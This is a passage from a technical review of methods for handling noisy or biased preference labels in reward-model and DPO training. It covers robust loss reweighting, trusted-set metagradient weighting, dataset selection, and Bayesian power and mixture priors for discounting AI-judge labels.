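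RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. At the chosen settings it couldn't reverse any label, because no weight could fall below 0.54. PLC-DPO did as well as RW-DPO, yet it spread its corrections almost evenly over flipped and unflipped labels, at least when the researchers recomputed those corrections from the final model. Finding the errors probably doesn't produce most of the gain if a method can reach 54% without finding them.

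Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. Some of that advantage may come from errors already in UltraFeedback, and some from both methods letting the policy move further in the same number of steps. DPO on unflipped labels rose from 37.8% after one pass through the data to 50.0% after two, while RW-DPO had already reached 48.8% after one. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting contradicted labels makes the margins larger. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the starting model would show how much of the advantage remains.

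The table also shows RW-DPO's win rate holding steady as flips were added, but this happened only after the second pass. After one pass, its win rate fell from 48.8% with no added flips to 31.6% with 30% added flips, while DPO's fell from 37.8% to 26.4%.

### Hard and minority labels

All these methods treat contradiction as a sign of error, so they are likely to suppress labels that are merely difficult or unpopular. For example, Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a reward model on about 17,000 HH-RLHF dialogues and sorted the comparisons by how their loss behaved over training. One group had consistently high loss, and another had unstable loss and nearly random predictions. The researchers openly counted both groups as noise, even though they read examples from the unstable group and found a number of pairs whose responses people would struggle to tell apart.

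They had some empirical support for this. A policy whose reward model was trained on only the best-fitting half of the comparisons beat one whose reward model was trained on all of them. But an average win rate mostly reflects common requests and tastes, so a model could improve on that measure and still serve a minority of users worse.

Accuracy on held-out human labels is a better test, because those labels include the annotators' dissenting choices. If filtering removed real information about the annotators, accuracy should fall. On HH-RLHF with no added flips, CRM raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.4%, which is evidence against such a loss on that dataset. On UltraFeedback, where the labels come from GPT-4's ratings, RW-DPO lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 65.1% with no added flips and from 65.3% to 61.2% with 30% added flips, even though the win rate rose. The damage to hard or minority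 labels seems to depend on the method and the data, and it may not show up in win rates alone.

Correcting single labels can affect many that were not flipped. When researchers flipped 10% of labels, RW-DPO flagged 12.8% of all comparisons, but only 24% of its flags fell on flipped labels. The rest fell on roughly 1,900 comparisons that the researchers had not changed. Some of these may have been mislabeled from the start, but the experiment does not show how many.

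Automatic estimates of the noise rate can make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues used a tool called Cleanlab to count suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a large set of human preferences. A developer who followed their rule for $\kappa$ would discard nearly half of SHP. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons, but Cleanlab checked single responses, so a good answer that lost to a better one looks mislabelled. This probably explains part of the high counts. Disagreement between people would also raise them.

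Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how many labels a method keeps, down-weights and reverses, and treating it as a warning if the method reverses far more labels than could plausibly be wrong. A developer could also show a sample of flagged comparisons to new annotators, or to the original ones if they are available. If people keep giving the flagged answer, the method is removing opinions. Until the developer has done this check, down-weighting is safer than reversal, because reversing an honest minority label turns it into a vote for the majority.

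### When the errors come from one source

Losing the source names does little harm if the sources labelled similar prompts. In the example of sources A and B, with 900 and 300 comparisons, suppose that B's labels are all reversed. One label in four is then wrong, and the wrong labels are scattered among right ones. A flip model with $\varepsilon$ at 0.25 turns the pooled 65% into 80% and recovers the correct margin of 1.39 without knowing which labels came from B. (It would do exactly the same if B's annotators sincerely preferred brief answers.)

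Now suppose that B labelled all the coding questions and A labelled everything else. Within coding, 80% of the labels favour the brief answer, and no other labels contradict them. The model learns that coders like brief answers, and B's reversed labels fit it well. Plain training would give brief coding answers a margin of 1.39, in the wrong direction. Correcting for an assumed 25% error rate makes this worse. At that rate, the flip model can't produce a majority larger than 75%, so fitting it to an 80% majority pushes the margin up without limit and makes the model nearly certain that the brief answers are better.

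The same failure can occur within a single topic. Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a minority of labels are wrong but all follow a second, consistent rule. For example, a source might always prefer the longer answer on prompts where the longer answer is better 70% of the time. Thirty per cent of its labels are then wrong, but a model that has learned to prefer longer answers agrees with every one of them. No label looks suspicious, and RW-DPO stays close to the wrong rule it starts from.

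Their simulations measure how much error less extreme cases cause. They concentrated the label flips on comparisons with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference, and gave the features a skewed distribution. The error is the angle between the learned and true preference directions, which was 8.8° with fully correct labels.

| Share flipped | Plain DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.9° | 13.9° |
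| 20% | 24.3° | 21.5° |
| 30% | 37.0° | 35.8° |
| 40% | 58.2° | 58.6° |

RW-DPO had the lowest average error in this test, but it removed only about a quarter of the extra error at 10% flips and none at 40%. Under purely random flips, by contrast, the average angle was about 22° for both methods. Random flips add noise to the direction without biasing it, and the robust methods improved the size of the fitted preference rather than its direction.

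Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in SelectiveRM. The method relies on correct labels being more consistent across similar texts than wrong ones, but labels from a source with a systematic bias can be perfectly consistent. The pair of models in CRM offers little protection either, because both learn from the same data and will pick up the same bias. Most of the experiments with these methods use independent random flips, so they provide little evidence of how a method would handle a biased source.

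Developers may want to try recovering the sources before correcting any labels. They can often match prompts in a merged dataset against the public datasets that went into it, and may be able to separate the rest by formatting or response style. Even a rough grouping by likely source would let them train on one group and test on another, which can expose a batch of reversed or biased labels that look normal individually.

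## Using a small trusted set to weight or select sources

Checking whether sources agree can't expose a bias that most of them share. Detecting such a bias takes outside evidence, usually a trusted set, a small set of comparisons the developer takes as correct. A handful of trusted comparisons can determine the sign of a reward. With a larger set, the developer can weight each source, or even each comparison, by how much training on it improves the model's predictions of the trusted labels.

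### The two-level problem

The developer searches for weights $w_i$ on the training comparisons such that the model trained with them does well on the trusted set:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\ L_{\text{trusted}}\big(\hat\theta(w)\big), \qquad \hat\theta(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\ell_i$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on comparison $i$. The inner problem is ordinary training. The trusted comparisons appear only in the outer problem, where they judge the result. *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* (2021) describes the same set-up for classifiers and notes that the brute-force solution is to train a new model for every combination of weights.

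In the earlier example, source A has 900 comparisons, 80% for X, and source B has 300, 80% for Y. If A has weight 1 and B has weight $w$, the weighted share for X is $(720 + 60w)/(900 + 300w)$. If 80% of the trusted labels favour X, the best weight for B is 0. If 70% favour X, it is 0.6. If 80% favour Y, the best solution drops A and keeps B. The weights can produce any share for X between 20% and 80%, and they are chosen to produce the share that best fits the trusted labels.

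The developer could have estimated a single margin directly from the trusted set. Weighting becomes useful when the reward model has millions of parameters, because a few hundred trusted comparisons are too few to fit them but may be enough to choose which large source to train on.

Weighting individual labels gives more freedom than weighting sources. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, separate weights for the two directions of a label can recover what DPO would learn from clean data. If a share $q$ of the noisy labels favours X and the clean share is $\eta$, each label for X has to count

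$$\frac{\eta\,(1-q)}{(1-\eta)\,q}$$

times as much as each label for Y. When random flips have cut an 80% majority to 68%, the ratio is 1.88.

Reweighting is a wasteful way to repair a reversed source because weights can't be negative. If B's labels are reversed, each of the 60 labels for X must count 16 times as much as each of the 240 for Y. That reduces the effective sample size to about 92, while signed trust would invert B's labels and keep all 300. If B were wrong every time, no weights could recover the right ranking from it.

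### Metagradient descent

Driss and colleagues search for the weights with metagradients, which are derivatives of the trusted loss with respect to the weights, taken through the training process. For a single training step of size $h$, the metagradient is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{trusted}}}{\partial w_i} = -h\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i.$$

A comparison therefore gains weight if training on it lowers the loss on the trusted set, and loses weight if it raises that loss. The calculation is harder over a full training run because each step changes the starting point of every later step.

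*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made the full calculation practical. Standard automatic differentiation stores the result of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a toy image classifier. The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few snapshots of training and works backwards from the end, rerunning the stretches between snapshots. For 1,000 training steps, with each stretch split into ten, it keeps about 30 snapshots and runs the training four times. The reruns must match the original exactly, so the order of the data and all other randomness have to be fixed. Engstrom and colleagues also found that standard training often gives infinite or unhelpful metagradients, so they had to make the outcome of training respond more smoothly to the weights by changing the training routine.

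Driss and colleagues start every comparison at weight 1 and then repeat these steps:

1. Train the reward model on the weighted data for one segment of the run, typically 5% to 10% of it.
2. Compute the metagradient of the trusted loss through that segment.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the trusted loss, setting any negative weight to zero.
4. Continue with the next segment. At the end of the run, reset the model but keep the weights.

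Segmenting allows ten or twenty weight updates per run instead of one, but very short segments don't work well. Older methods differentiated through a single training step. Driss and colleagues found that this did significantly worse, and they think it may explain some earlier negative results with reweighting.

A separate weight for each comparison has two drawbacks. It means learning 155,577 numbers from a few thousand trusted labels, and it gives no weight to comparisons that arrive later. The alternative is a rule that predicts the weight from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. An existing model turns the prompt and each of the two responses into 1,536 numbers, and the rule computes

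$$w = \log\big(1 + e^{a \cdot \phi + b}\big),$$

where $\phi$ contains all 4,608 numbers and training sets $a$ and $b$. With 45,000 human comparisons, this rule gave about the same test loss as separate weights. It doesn't use the source's name, so it can separate sources only by what their comparisons contain.

The weights also transfer to larger models. Driss and colleagues learned them with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters, froze them, and used them to train models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Weighted training beat unweighted training at every size. A rule learned with 45,000 human comparisons also helped when they applied it to all 155,577, most of which had not been used to learn it. A developer therefore has to compute metagradients only for the small model and a subset of the data.

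### Results on Arena's data

The largest experiment, mentioned at the start, re-weighted Arena's 155,577 comparisons towards mathematics, science and coding (STEM), which cut the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. The trusted set was 6,796 STEM comparisons with labels from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness, and another 6,796 served as the test set. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gave to the correct label rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. That is a large gain from changing only the weights, but the model was still a weak judge of STEM answers.

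Developers can also use a trusted set to select comparisons. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes this as a hard version of reweighting, in which dropped comparisons get a weight of zero. Influence functions estimate how the loss on the trusted set would change without a given comparison. TracIn estimates this by adding up gradient products like the one above at several points in training, and TRAK uses randomly compressed gradients. Driss and colleagues compared all three with weighting in a separate STEM experiment. Weighting reached a loss of 0.578. The last column gives the share of kept comparisons whose label favours the shorter response. That share was 40.3% in the full data.

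| Method | Loss, keeping 90% | Loss, keeping 10% | Shorter response preferred, keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

TRAK's loss of 0.619 was the lowest for any selection method. Keeping only the top 10% raised the loss far above the chance level of 0.693 for all three methods. The models may have learned to prefer short answers, but the length counts don't prove it. Weighting also beat selection on three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033, although each selection result comes from a single run.

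Influence scores may be more useful for finding a known bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) flipped labels to create a bias towards longer or more sycophantic answers, and influence scores detected the flipped labels better than any baseline. The paper calls a purpose-built validation set crucial, so the developer must already suspect a bias to look for it.

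To test resistance to bad data, Driss and colleagues added the 10,000 bot-made or adversarial comparisons to between 10,000 and 100,000 human ones. The trusted set was 3,000 comparisons from Expert, a selection of Arena votes on sophisticated prompts. Without weighting, the bad data could raise the test loss, especially when there were few human comparisons. Weighting restored performance in almost all cases, and the bots' weights declined during training even though the algorithm had no information about which comparisons came from bots.

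They used the same trusted set to weight the mix of 45,000 human-labelled and 110,000 Gemini-labelled comparisons. With equal weights, the mix had done no better than the human data alone. Gemini's labels match those of Arena's users 68% of the time. With weighting, the Gemini data on its own did almost as well as the human data, and the mix did best, so equal weighting had evidently wasted useful information in the AI labels. But Expert consists of Arena users' votes, so the users' labels count as correct whenever Gemini's differ. Both Expert experiments also rely on only 547 test comparisons, too few to measure small differences reliably.

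Another way to use AI labels is to correct their average error. These methods generally measure how AI and human labels differ on examples that have both, then adjust the loss on the rest. This works if the human-labelled examples are representative. *DeDPO* (2026) applies debiased estimation to image generators and reports results that match or exceed training on human labels alone. These results don't show whether the approach also works for text reward models.

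The trusted comparisons could also serve as ordinary training data. Driss and colleagues tested which use was better by adding between about 1,700 and 6,796 trusted STEM comparisons to a set of 33,000 human comparisons. They used the STEM comparisons only for training, used them only to set weights, or split them, with 250 for weights and the rest for training. The split gave the lowest test loss for every number of STEM comparisons tested. Most of the trusted comparisons were therefore more useful as training data, as long as a few hundred were held back to set the weights.

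The theoretical argument uses a linear regression with fewer trusted examples than coefficients. The source labels have a small, consistent error on half the inputs. Fine-tuning on the trusted examples can't remove that error, because there are too few to determine every coefficient. Choosing the best subset of source examples removes it completely as the source grows. The proof assumes a perfect search over subsets and a source with enough clean examples to choose from.

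The outer objective can be a ranking objective instead of a loss on comparisons. Driss and colleagues also chose weights so that the reward model would rank language models in the same order as human votes did. Over nine tests on models held out from the weighting, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95. The ranking objective was useful only for choosing weights, since training the reward model directly on it did worse than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

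All seven authors have a stake in these results. Four work at Arena, which supplied most of the data, and three work at Hiddenweights, which aims to automate AI training and was co-founded by one of them, Andrew Ilyas. Their paper appeared only in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to replicate it. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers some support from a different task. Weighting synthetic conversations against real validation data helped in all three environments tested, though adding them without weighting sometimes hurt.

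### Choosing whole datasets

Developers more often make this choice for whole datasets. They train on several candidate mixes and keep the one that scores best on a benchmark, which then serves as the trusted set. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared three collections on RewardBench:

| Training data | Comparisons | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing mix of eight sources | 700,000 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
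| Seven datasets of their own choice | 378,000 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| The same seven after filtering | 80,000 | 92.5 | 93.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of datasets, and filtering within them added only about a point. The filtering also relied on the researchers' own judgment. They ranked synthetic comparisons with another reward model, ArmoRM, which often gave an 8-billion-parameter model's answers higher scores than a 70-billion-parameter model's. Believing that larger models write better answers, they subtracted a fixed amount from the smaller model's scores. Further filtering later raised the RewardBench scores to 95.5 and 96.8, but they could not tell whether the reward models had improved or had overfitted the benchmark. (Some training prompts also overlapped with the benchmark's, a problem for the discussion of testing.)

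For Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025, Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each popular public dataset and one on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 of the model trained on the best single dataset, which was itself a mixture. The ranking of datasets depended heavily on the benchmark. The model trained on a set of 100,000 Arena votes scored highest on a test of human preferences, at 69.4, but averaged only 61.7 overall. The model trained on Infinity-Preference scored highest on RewardBench and averaged 67.3 overall.

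The model trained on a version of Anthropic's harmlessness and red-teaming data had the lowest average, 44.8. Its accuracy on the human preference test was 41.9%, below chance. This could be because the red-teaming labels are reversed or because correct labels reward refusals, and a developer should find out which before dropping the dataset.

A developer can also remove one dataset at a time from a mix. In *Think Twice* (2025), removing the Skywork data lowered the score on the RMB benchmark by 5.0 points, while removing Code-Preference-Pairs lowered it by 0.7. The Skywork data was the mix's only source of safety comparisons, which explains the large drop. A dataset can still be useful if removing it causes only a small drop, because another dataset in the mix may contain similar data.

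Other recent work uses smaller, selected mixes. *When Data is the Algorithm* combines parts of five public datasets into UltraMix, which is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, one of the five, and performs better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on only 82,000 comparisons, from HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and in-house data.

Skywork-Reward-V2 used a trusted set of human-verified comparisons more directly. Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on the trusted set alone and used it, together with their best general model, to decide which public labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversals. When two older reward models were used instead, agreement was 71% and 60%. The trusted set thus made reversing labels far safer, at least as judged by that team's annotators.

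Human guidance also helped the final reward model. After eight rounds, the full procedure reached a benchmark score of 83, compared with 74 to 75 for a version that filtered with only AI judges and a reward model. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model also did better, averaging 40.9 on four tests of its answers, compared with 34.4 for one trained with the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model.

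### How large the trusted set must be, and who labels it

The necessary size of the trusted set depends on how many choices the developer uses it to make and how small a difference in accuracy they need to detect. Suppose reward models trained on two mixes of sources disagree on a fifth of comparisons. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference, detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy takes about 150 trusted comparisons, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,700.

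Setting a separate weight for each comparison is much riskier. When Driss and colleagues fitted 155,577 weights to the 3,000 Expert comparisons, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones overfitted the trusted set. They used another 100 comparisons to decide when to stop. A developer therefore needs separate sets of trusted comparisons to set the weights, decide when to stop and run the final test.

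Training a reward model on trusted data alone takes far more trusted comparisons than using them to weight or select other sources. Liu and colleagues recommend on the order of 100,000. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison.

Careful annotators can disagree about the trusted labels. When people relabelled the Skywork-Reward-V2 trusted set without AI tools, they matched its labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones. A different team would probably have produced a noticeably different trusted set, especially on subjective comparisons.

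Any bias in the trusted set passes into the weights. Suppose people are evenly split between longer and shorter answers, but the trusted annotators choose the longer one 70% of the time. The earlier formula then gives each label for a longer answer 2.33 times the weight of each label for a shorter one. A few thousand biased labels can therefore bias a training set of any size. If the same annotators also labelled the test comparisons, this bias would look like an improvement.

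A trusted set can also undervalue sources on topics it doesn't cover. If it contains only STEM questions, a good source of poetry comparisons may lose its weight because it doesn't help with STEM. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) handles competing goals by weighting whole datasets against several validation sets at once. The developer still has to decide how much each goal matters, and prioritizing a goal lowers the loss on its validation set.

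Weighting sources with a trusted set assumes that the set is correct, so the choice of set determines which source is favoured. In one experiment, *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses training data containing both chosen and rejected responses and a validation set containing only chosen ones, so a successful method should give the chosen group more weight. If the validation set contained only rejected responses, the same method should favour the rejected group.

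Using a trusted set to weight other sources means treating its labels as correct. That decision can rest on evidence everyone accepts when answers are checkable, such as whether a proof is valid, but on questions of taste the developer is choosing whose taste counts. A developer using a power prior must also decide how far to discount an older source, unless the discount is estimated from the data. Because the trusted set is small, the developer can have several people label each comparison, publish their instructions, and learn the weights again with a trusted set from a different group. If a source gets a high weight with one group's labels and almost none with the other's, its weight depends on who labelled the trusted set, and the developer may need more than one reward function.

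## Choosing a prior that gives way to contrary data

A set of human comparisons can be too small to train on and still contradict a much larger source. Suppose an AI judge has compared style X with style Y 400 times and picked X 280 times (70%). A developer then collects 40 human comparisons, and only 16 (40%) favour X. To estimate $\theta$, the share of people who prefer X, the developer has to decide how much weight to give the judge's labels.

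One option is to turn the judge's labels into a prior. The usual prior for a share is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts roughly like a earlier votes for X and b for Y. Starting from the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), the judge's labels give Beta(281, 121). Adding the human labels gives Beta(297, 145), whose mean is 0.67. This method gives the judge's labels full trust and amounts to a pooled fit. Because the judge's labels outnumber the human ones ten to one, the margin is +0.72 in favour of X. The human labels alone give a margin of −0.41, which ranks Y above X.

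### Checking for conflict first

Before combining the two sources, the developer can check whether the human result is one that the prior made plausible. Evans and Moshonov's check starts from the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible result before anyone sees the new data. If $m(t)$ is the probability of $t$ human votes for X, the check computes

$$P = \Pr\big(m(T) \le m(t_{\text{obs}})\big),$$

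the total probability of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. The judge's prior predicts 28 votes for X out of 40, give or take 3. It gives 16 votes a probability of 0.00012, and $P$ is 0.0002, so the conflict is clear.

*Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) traces this kind of check to Box in 1980 and explains why it should use only the part of the data that determines the likelihood. Here that part is the number of votes for X, because the order in which the votes arrived is irrelevant to whether the prior was right. With continuous data, though not with counts, $P$ can change when the analyst expresses the same result on another scale. *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) corrects this with an invariant version.

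According to *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015), analysts should check the sampling model before the prior, and they can check parts of a prior separately. A developer could therefore test the judge topic by topic and might find that it disagrees with people about essays but not about code.

Passing the check is weak evidence when there are few new labels. If 22 of the 40 people had chosen X, $P$ would have been 0.07, and the check would have passed at the usual 5% threshold despite a 15-point gap between the judge and the people.

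Adding human labels reduces only the sampling error in those labels. For normally distributed data, *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) shows that as the new sample grows, $P$ settles at a value set by how many of the prior's standard deviations separate the truth from the prior's centre. The judge's prior is too narrow because its standard deviation, 2.3 points, reflects only the number of labels from the judge and leaves out any real difference between the judge's preference and the human one. With 40,000 labels from the judge, the standard deviation would be 0.23 points, and a true human share of 69% would then count as a severe conflict.

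A developer can always pass the check by making the prior vaguer. For count data, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) finds that a uniform prior gives a $P$ of exactly 1, because every result is equally probable. It suggests replacing a prior that fails the check with a less informative one, but *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* warns that widening a prior just to avoid conflict biases the analysis. The developer needs some principle for how much to weaken the prior, because the check measures only how surprising the data are under the prior.

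### Discounting the judge by a fixed amount

The power prior raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$p(\theta) \propto L(\theta \mid \text{judge})^{\gamma}\, p_0(\theta),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior from before the judge's labels. At $\gamma = 1$ this is full trust, and at $\gamma = 0$ it ignores the judge. A power of 0.1 makes the judge's 400 labels count as 40, of which 28 favour X. Together with the human labels and the uniform start, this gives Beta(45, 37) and an estimate of 0.55.

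The power prior is easy to use with a reward model. The developer multiplies the loss on each of the judge's comparisons by $\gamma$ and leaves the human comparisons at full weight, so a constant weight on a source, including one learned from a trusted set, is already a power prior. A power prior differs from a trust coefficient, which multiplies the margin instead of the loss. With a power of 0.1, the judge's 70% is still an estimate of the human share, but it has the weight of only 40 labels. With a trust coefficient of 0.1, the same 70% would imply a true margin of 8.5, because the judge's margin is taken to be a tenth of the true one.

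A power of 0.1 may seem arbitrary, but it corresponds to an assumption about how much sources differ. Zhang, Zhang and Roychoudhury (2026), in *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors*, give the formula for normally distributed estimates. If the true values for the two sources vary around a common mean with standard deviation $\tau$, the matching power is

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + 2n\tau^2/\sigma^2},$$

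where $n$ is the number of earlier observations and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observation. For the judge, $n$ is 400 and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.21, so a power of 0.1 means a $\tau$ of 4.9 points, or a typical gap of about 7 points between the judge and people. The observed gap is 30.

The power should fall as the judge produces more labels, because extra labels reduce the judge's sampling error but don't bring its preferences any closer to people's. Under the formula, with $\tau$ fixed at 4.9 points, 4,000 judge labels would count as 44 human ones, and no number of them would count as more than 45. A developer who keeps the power at 0.1 while generating ten times as many AI labels is assuming that the judge's preferences have become much closer to people's.

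The weakness of a fixed power is that it applies the same discount whatever the human labels are. If 28 of the 40 people had agreed with the judge, the developer would still have discarded nine-tenths of the judge's labels.

### Estimating the discount from the data

The normalized power prior is meant to fix this by treating $\gamma$ as unknown and estimating it together with $\theta$. The developer puts a beta prior on $\gamma$, often the uniform one. Ideally, $\gamma$ would move towards 1 when the sources agree and towards 0 when they conflict.

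Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, prove that a normalized power prior can discount old data that conflict with the new data, but can't give full weight to old data that agree. When the new data match the old perfectly, a Beta(p, q) prior on the power $\gamma$ becomes at most about Beta(p + ½, q), even with unlimited data. The mean of a uniform prior, for example, rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. They illustrate this with two trials of the same pair of drugs, which found risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17, yet the estimated distribution of $\gamma$ hardly moved from its prior.

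They explain that the power depends on how much data sets differ, so the relevant sample size is the number of data sets. There are only two, the old one and the new one, and adding observations to each can't make up for having so few data sets. In the running example, 28 human votes for X would match the judge exactly, but by their formula the average power would rise only from 0.50 to 0.53.

In *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) extend the proof to generalized linear models. The result covers simple reward models, because a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features is a logistic regression, which is a generalized linear model. They also prove that any fixed difference between the data sets, however small, drives the power to zero as both grow. With enough labels, a judge that differs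 from people by one point would lose all its influence.

With realistic amounts of data, the discount can be too slow instead. Pawel and colleagues consider a case where the new data are precise enough to pin down the answer and the old estimate is three standard errors away from it. Even then, the distribution of the power has only a slight peak near 0.1. For the judge and the 40 people, a uniform prior on the power gives an average power of about 0.13 and an estimate of about 0.51, so the judge still cancels most of the human preference for Y.

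There are several ways around the problem:

- The developer can fix the power using outside knowledge of how similar the sources are.
- A prior on the power can put most of its weight near 1, which makes near-complete pooling possible.
- An empirical Bayes approach picks the single power that makes the new data most probable, and it can reach 1. In the running example it picks about 0.009, so the judge's 400 labels count as 3 or 4 and the estimate is 0.42.
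- Shen and colleagues choose the beta prior by specifying how the power should behave when the data sets agree and when they differ by the largest tolerable amount.

Shen and colleagues' approach has the advantage that the developer must write down a tolerance, such as a ten-point difference between the judge and people, before seeing the human labels.

### Mixture priors

The robust mixture prior, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced for clinical trials in 2014, doesn't shrink the judge's sample. It combines two priors. One treats the judge's labels as fully relevant, and the other ignores them:

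$$p(\theta) = w\,\text{Beta}(281, 121) + (1-w)\,\text{Beta}(1, 1).$$

After the human labels arrive, each part updates in the ordinary way, and the weight moves towards the part that predicted the labels better:

$$w' = \frac{w f_1}{w f_1 + (1-w) f_2}.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities of the human result under the two parts of the prior. Under the judge's part, 16 votes out of 40 had a probability of 0.000124. Under the uniform part, each of the 41 possible counts has the same probability, 0.0244, almost 200 times as much. If the judge's part starts with a weight of 80%, the human votes reduce that weight to 2%, and the estimate is 0.41, almost the same as from the human labels alone.

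The next table repeats the calculation for other human results, with the same 280 out of 400 from the judge.

| Human votes for X, out of 40 | Full trust | Power of 0.1 | Mixture | Judge's final weight in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 96% |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 90% |
| 22 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 46% |
| 18 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 14% |
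| 16 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 2% |

The mixture uses nearly all the judge's information when people roughly agree with it and almost none when they clearly don't. In between, it is sensitive to a few votes. Going from 20 votes for X to 18 changes the share of human votes for X by 5 points and the mixture's estimate by 10. At 20 votes, the posterior has a narrow peak near 0.68 and a wide one near 0.50, so its mean of 0.58 describes neither well. In such cases, a developer should look at the two parts separately and probably collect more human labels.

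The starting weight matters less than one might expect. In the original example, the judge ends with a weight of 0.5% if it starts at 50%, and 4.4% if it starts at 90%. Developers who are unsure about the starting weight could give it a prior of its own, but the estimate would be the same as if they fixed the weight at that prior's average, as Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) prove in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights*. They suggest choosing the weight from a short list of values, such as 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%.

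The vague part needs more care than the weight. Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture priors for replication studies*, point out that an infinitely wide vague part would send the informative part's weight to 1 whatever the conflict. A very wide prior spreads its probability so thinly that it gives any particular result almost none, so even a badly wrong informative prior predicts better. This can catch out a developer who puts the prior on the margin, where there is no natural limit on the width. With a normal vague part centred on zero, the judge's final weight depends on its standard deviation as follows:

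| Standard deviation of the vague part | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's final weight | 3% | 12% | 58% | 93% |

Giving the vague part of the prior a standard deviation of 1,000 restores the judge's influence almost completely. Schmidli and colleagues recommend a vague part that contains as much information as a single observation, which here means a standard deviation of about 2.

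A single weight for the judge has the same weakness as a single reliability estimate when accuracy varies by topic. Giving each topic its own mixture solves that, but then a conflict on essays doesn't affect the judge's weight on poetry. Neuenschwander and colleagues describe a compromise in which all the mixtures share one unknown weight. If that weight has a Beta(4, 1) prior, the judge's weight starts at 80% on every topic. Learning that its labels are irrelevant on one topic lowers the weight to 67% on the others, and learning that they are relevant raises it to 83%. A prior on the weight does change the estimates here, because the topics share that weight.

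### Why the tails of the prior matter

Whether contrary data can overrule a prior depends on the prior's tails, or how quickly its probability falls off far from the centre. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) summarises this point, citing a 2012 review by O'Hagan and Pericchi. Conjugate priors, which are convenient because they keep the same form after updating, have light tails, so the posterior is always a compromise between prior and data. A heavy-tailed prior loses nearly all its influence when the data strongly conflict with it.

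The reason is easiest to see with margins. A prior centred on $\mu$ pulls the estimate $m$ towards $\mu$ with a strength equal to the slope of its log density. For a normal prior with standard deviation $s$, the pull is

$$\frac{|m-\mu|}{s^2},$$

which keeps growing with distance. The further the data are from the prior, the harder the prior resists, and the posterior mean divides the gap in the same proportion whether the gap is small or enormous. For a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails, the pull is

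$$\frac{2|m-\mu|}{s^2 + (m-\mu)^2}.$$

The Cauchy prior's pull rises at first with distance from $\mu$, then falls back towards zero. The judge's labels put $\mu$ at 0.85 and $s$ at 0.11. At a distance of 0.1, the two priors pull about equally hard, with a strength of 8 for the normal and 9 for the Cauchy. At the human estimate, 1.25 away, the normal prior pulls with a strength of 105 and the Cauchy prior with 1.6. The normal prior puts the share preferring X at 0.67, as full trust did, and the Cauchy prior puts it at about 0.46. With 40 human labels, even a pull of 1.6 has some effect, which would be smaller with more human labels or a wider gap between the judge and human estimates.

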